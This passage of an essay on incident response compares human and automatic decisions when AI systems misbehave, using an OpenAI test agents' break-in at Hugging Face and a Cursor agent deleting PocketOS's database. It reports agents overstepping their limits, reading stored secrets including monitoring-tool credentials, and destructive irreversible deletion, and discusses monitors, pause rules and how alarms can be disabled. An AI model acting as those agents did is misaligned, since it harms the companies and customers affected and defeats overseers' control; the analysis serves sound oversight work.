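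The attack on Hugging Face was persistent as well as fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute on average. That period must include some preparation before the break-in. One analyst could perhaps follow that pace for an hour, but nobody could do so for a whole weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system sorting security signals first flagged the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't always happen before.

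### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took about nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. Crane's own post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes a single command that needed no confirmation.

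Nine seconds is only about twice as long as the airline pilots took to begin responding to a surprise stall. Someone watching the PocketOS agent would also have had to recognise a danger they had never seen, and may have had no way to interrupt the command once the agent had sent it.

The recovery took far longer than the deletion. Crane publicly contacted Railway, the company that hosted the database, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. But Crane's post quotes an earlier public reply from Cooper, so the delay wasn't simply because nobody at Railway had heard about the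 problem. Whatever caused the delay, most of the harm to customers happened slowly enough for people to have acted.

### Too little time, or too little notice?

| Event | First warning | Response to the warning | Action to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before trading began | Nobody acted on the e-mails | About 45 minutes after trading began |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks before the break-in | OpenAI staff let the test continue | OpenAI stopped the tests after the attack had ended |
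| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | 12.03 | Staff investigated | From 17.37 |
| PocketOS | None reported | None | None before the deletion was complete |

Only the PocketOS deletion happened too fast for any human decision. At Knight, someone reading the alerts would have had an hour and a half to find the missed server. OpenAI had two weeks between the first alert and the break-in.

OpenAI's staff did notice the alert of 27 June, and they investigated it and correctly identified its source. They may have been reassured that the source was a hacking test, since such a test might produce odd network activity. But identifying the program that set off an alarm doesn't show whether that program is under control. The Vincennes crew's mistaken explanation also fitted everything they were hearing.

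OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But hindsight makes the alert look more alarming than it did to the people on call. Their advice was reasonable given the odds if they had seen a hundred similar alerts come to nothing, but careless if they had seen only two, so an outsider can't judge it without knowing the number.

A different delay came after people knew something was wrong. At Knight after the market opened, and at OpenAI on 19 July, staff kept the system running while they tried to find out what was happening. The captain in the burning house got his men out before trying to find out what was wrong. Knight probably lost more money by trying to diagnose the problem before stopping the system than by thinking slowly.

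These cases are a biased sample because companies seldom publish a timeline of an incident that a responder stopped in the first minute. They show where a response can fail, but not how often it does.

### Should the first response be automatic?

One way to avoid these delays is to automate the first decision. Bainbridge recommended this for failures that allow only a few seconds to respond, as the PocketOS deletion did. A program can also halt a suspicious test while people are asleep or away. The alert of 19 July, for example, came just after five on a Sunday morning in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

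The opposing view is that a mistaken shutdown also does harm, and that a person can see reasons not to act that a program would miss. Knight's order-sending system carried about 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it over a false alarm would have delayed many customers' orders. At a hospital or an electricity company, a mistaken shutdown could kill people.

Hugging Face faced a mild version of this problem during the attack. Its staff submitted logs full of real attack commands to commercial AI models to work out what the agents had done. The providers' automatic safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and still finished the analysis in hours. A victim without the hardware or staff to do that might not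 have been able to complete the analysis.

Automatic responses can also repeat human errors, and do so faster. A program that reversed the latest software change as soon as trading looked odd would have repeated Knight's mistake. Attackers who learned what triggers a shutdown could set it off on purpose or disable the alarm it depends on. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's own security-monitoring tool.

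The disagreement is partly about quantities. If a person would always decide correctly after looking into the alarm, an immediate automatic stop does less harm on average when

q × h × t > (1 − q) × s

Here q is the chance that the alarm is real, h is the harm per minute if it is, t is the number of minutes the person needs to decide, and s is the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Suppose a failing trading system loses $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average, and a mistaken shutdown costs $2 million. If a person takes ten minutes to decide, the automatic stop is better if more than about one alarm in 50 is real. If the person takes one minute, more than one alarm in six must be real for the automatic stop to be better.

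So automation is easier to justify when alerts take longer to reach a competent person and when a mistaken shutdown does less damage. For a new AI system, q and h are mostly guesswork. An organisation has much more control over s, because it can design a stop that affects only one system and is easy to reverse.

After these incidents, two companies changed their procedures to use both people and machines. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions finds something worrying. If its teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

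Under this rule, a person still makes the decision, but pauses the test if in doubt. The captain of the Vincennes applied the same burden of proof when deciding whether to fire a missile at an aircraft. It makes sense for pausing a test, because somebody can restart it, but not for firing a missile.

If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13.03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes the rule would have covered the alert, which came from a different monitoring tool, and that pausing would have worked at once. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. An alert alone might not have prevented the break-in, since staff received one two weeks before it and let the test continue. The 30-minute deadline addresses that mistake better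 than the extra monitoring does.

Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes the company's explanation that people who deleted data through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion that another program requested took effect immediately. People now have two days to decide instead of nine seconds.

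Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. This would stop a bad deletion before it began, but people who confirm deletions all day may start approving them without looking, much as pilots and students followed a machine's wrong advice. A delay doesn't interrupt ordinary work, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Crane noticed the problem within ten minutes, while OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until nine days after it happened. A delay also cannot bring back data that someone has already copied.

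### Eight judgements in an AI crisis

The table below lists hypotheses inferred from firefighting, aviation, medicine and the other fields covered so far, and from the few incidents above. It shows whether people have reliable cues and practice with feedback, the two conditions for trusting an intuition. It then shows whether they can undo the action and how long they can safely wait.

| Judgement | Cues | Practice | Can people undo it? | Time available | Suggested approach |
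|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing something wrong | Good for staff who know normal behaviour | Daily | Nothing to undo | Seconds to minutes | Quick judgement, backed by alarms |
| Stopping one system | A limit or an unexplained change is enough | Drills can supply it | Usually | Seconds to minutes | A rule set in advance, automatic if people are too slow |
| Ruling out a false alarm | Mixed, as a harmless explanation often fits | Frequent, but with poor feedback | Yes, but harm continues meanwhile | Minutes | A quick check with a deadline |
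| Judging how far it has spread | Incomplete and sometimes misleading | Rare | Yes, by revising the estimate | Hours | Deliberation, after containing the known part |
| Choosing services to shut down | Can't settle whose needs come first | Rare | Partly | Minutes to hours | Priorities agreed beforehand |
| Naming the culprit | Weak and easy to misread | Rare, with late feedback | Hard to take back in public | Days | Deliberation with shared evidence |
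| Retaliating | Depend on the culprit and the motive | Almost none | No | Usually days | Deliberation |
| Restarting | Good only after a diagnosis | Some | Yes, if someone is watching | Usually hours or days | Deliberation, then small steps |

Experience should help people most with noticing that something is wrong. Knight's senior staff saw the unusual position as soon as the market opened, even though their screen gave them little help. But a company may replace an AI model within months, whereas fires behave much as they did twenty years ago, so staff who have learned what is normal for one model may misjudge the next. Staff also can't stay attentive to a quiet screen for long, so they need alarms that reach someone.

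Stopping a system is easier than explaining its behaviour, because stopping it is right under many different explanations. The person on duty mainly needs a clear limit and the authority to act when it is crossed. The paramedic in the London exercise had this kind of authority. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

Halting an AI system can take days, even when the decision to halt it is quick. OpenAI's responders began stopping tests on 19 July, and on 23 July the company reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after responders began. It is now building tools that can find and halt all tests of a given type. An organisation that has never rehearsed a full shutdown may discover only in a crisis that it doesn't know where all the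 copies of a model are.

Ruling out a false alarm is the hardest judgement to place in the table. Security staff dismiss alerts all the time, which gives them plenty of practice but not reliable feedback. If they wrongly stop a test, annoyed colleagues tell them the same day, whereas the consequences of wrongly letting one continue may take two weeks to appear and may never be traced back to them. Years of such practice could teach people to dismiss alerts confidently without making them any better at it. A deadline after which they must pause protects against this, provided that pauses disrupt work little enough for people to keep obeying the rule.

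People can't judge how far a problem has spread by looking at the part they have found. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys, which it estimates took hours instead of the usual days. Good tools can therefore make this judgement much faster, but an early estimate will still tend to be too low because it includes only what people have already found. Responders should contain the known part first and avoid telling the public too soon that the rest is safe.

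Deciding which services to shut down means choosing between harms, and technical experience can't settle that choice. The harm depends heavily on how much is shut down. Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares, ten times as much as the system that failed, so disconnecting that system would have disrupted far less trading than closing the firm. A company that has already listed which systems it can cut off separately, and whom each one serves, has much less to argue about in the first few minutes.

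### Naming the culprit and retaliating

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that an AI agent system had carried it out but not whose. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely available model that had none. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a laboratory's internal test and not from an outsider misusing a model. The two companies found this out by comparing credentials and account names, not by intuition about how a certain kind of attacker behaves. Few people have had the practice needed to develop that intuition.

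Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In such a crisis, officials might have demanded an answer during the four days when Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, and a confident guess would have been dangerous. Even if they had identified the right company, officials would still have needed to know whether anyone had intended the attack. According to OpenAI, nobody had. Schneier nevertheless asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet.

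Even during an attack, when the case for retaliating quickly is strongest, a victim can usually defend itself without knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen credentials before it learned that the agents were OpenAI's. Officials therefore usually have time to deliberate before retaliating, and the advisers who talked President Kennedy through the consequences of an air strike are a better model for them than the crew of the Vincennes. If a victim could stop an attack only by striking at its source, officials would have to decide quickly, and they would need to have agreed beforehand what evidence they require.

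### Restarting too soon

People may rush a restart because it feels like the end of the crisis. After OpenAI's server failed in early July, responders had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July the agents reached the internet again. The staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

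People therefore need to diagnose the problem before restarting a system, even though they can stop it in an emergency without a diagnosis. They are likely to make a better diagnosis once the harm is no longer growing. Waiting probably did little harm to a research test, but it would do much more if patients or travellers relied on the service. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. Separate reviews also let people watch one restarted system closely and stop it again if something looks odd.

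### What crisis exercises have tested

The British emergency exercises tested judgements similar to several in the table. In London, the paramedic's early declaration resembled a decision to stop one system. The debate over evacuating the caravan site resembled choosing which services to shut down, and the air-crash exercise covered sharing the information people need to judge how far a problem has spread. None of these exercises involved an AI system, and no participant had to name an attacker or decide whether to retaliate.

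OpenAI plans regular automated tests of whether its alarms and barriers work. These should show whether an alarm goes off, but the alarm did go off on 27 June. An exercise to test the staff on call would send them an unannounced weekend alert that seems to have a harmless explanation, then measure how long they take to pause the system and whether everything actually stops. The exercises would also need to include false alarms, or staff could pass by shutting everything down each time. The alerts should also vary between exercises, as Casner recommended for pilots' drills.
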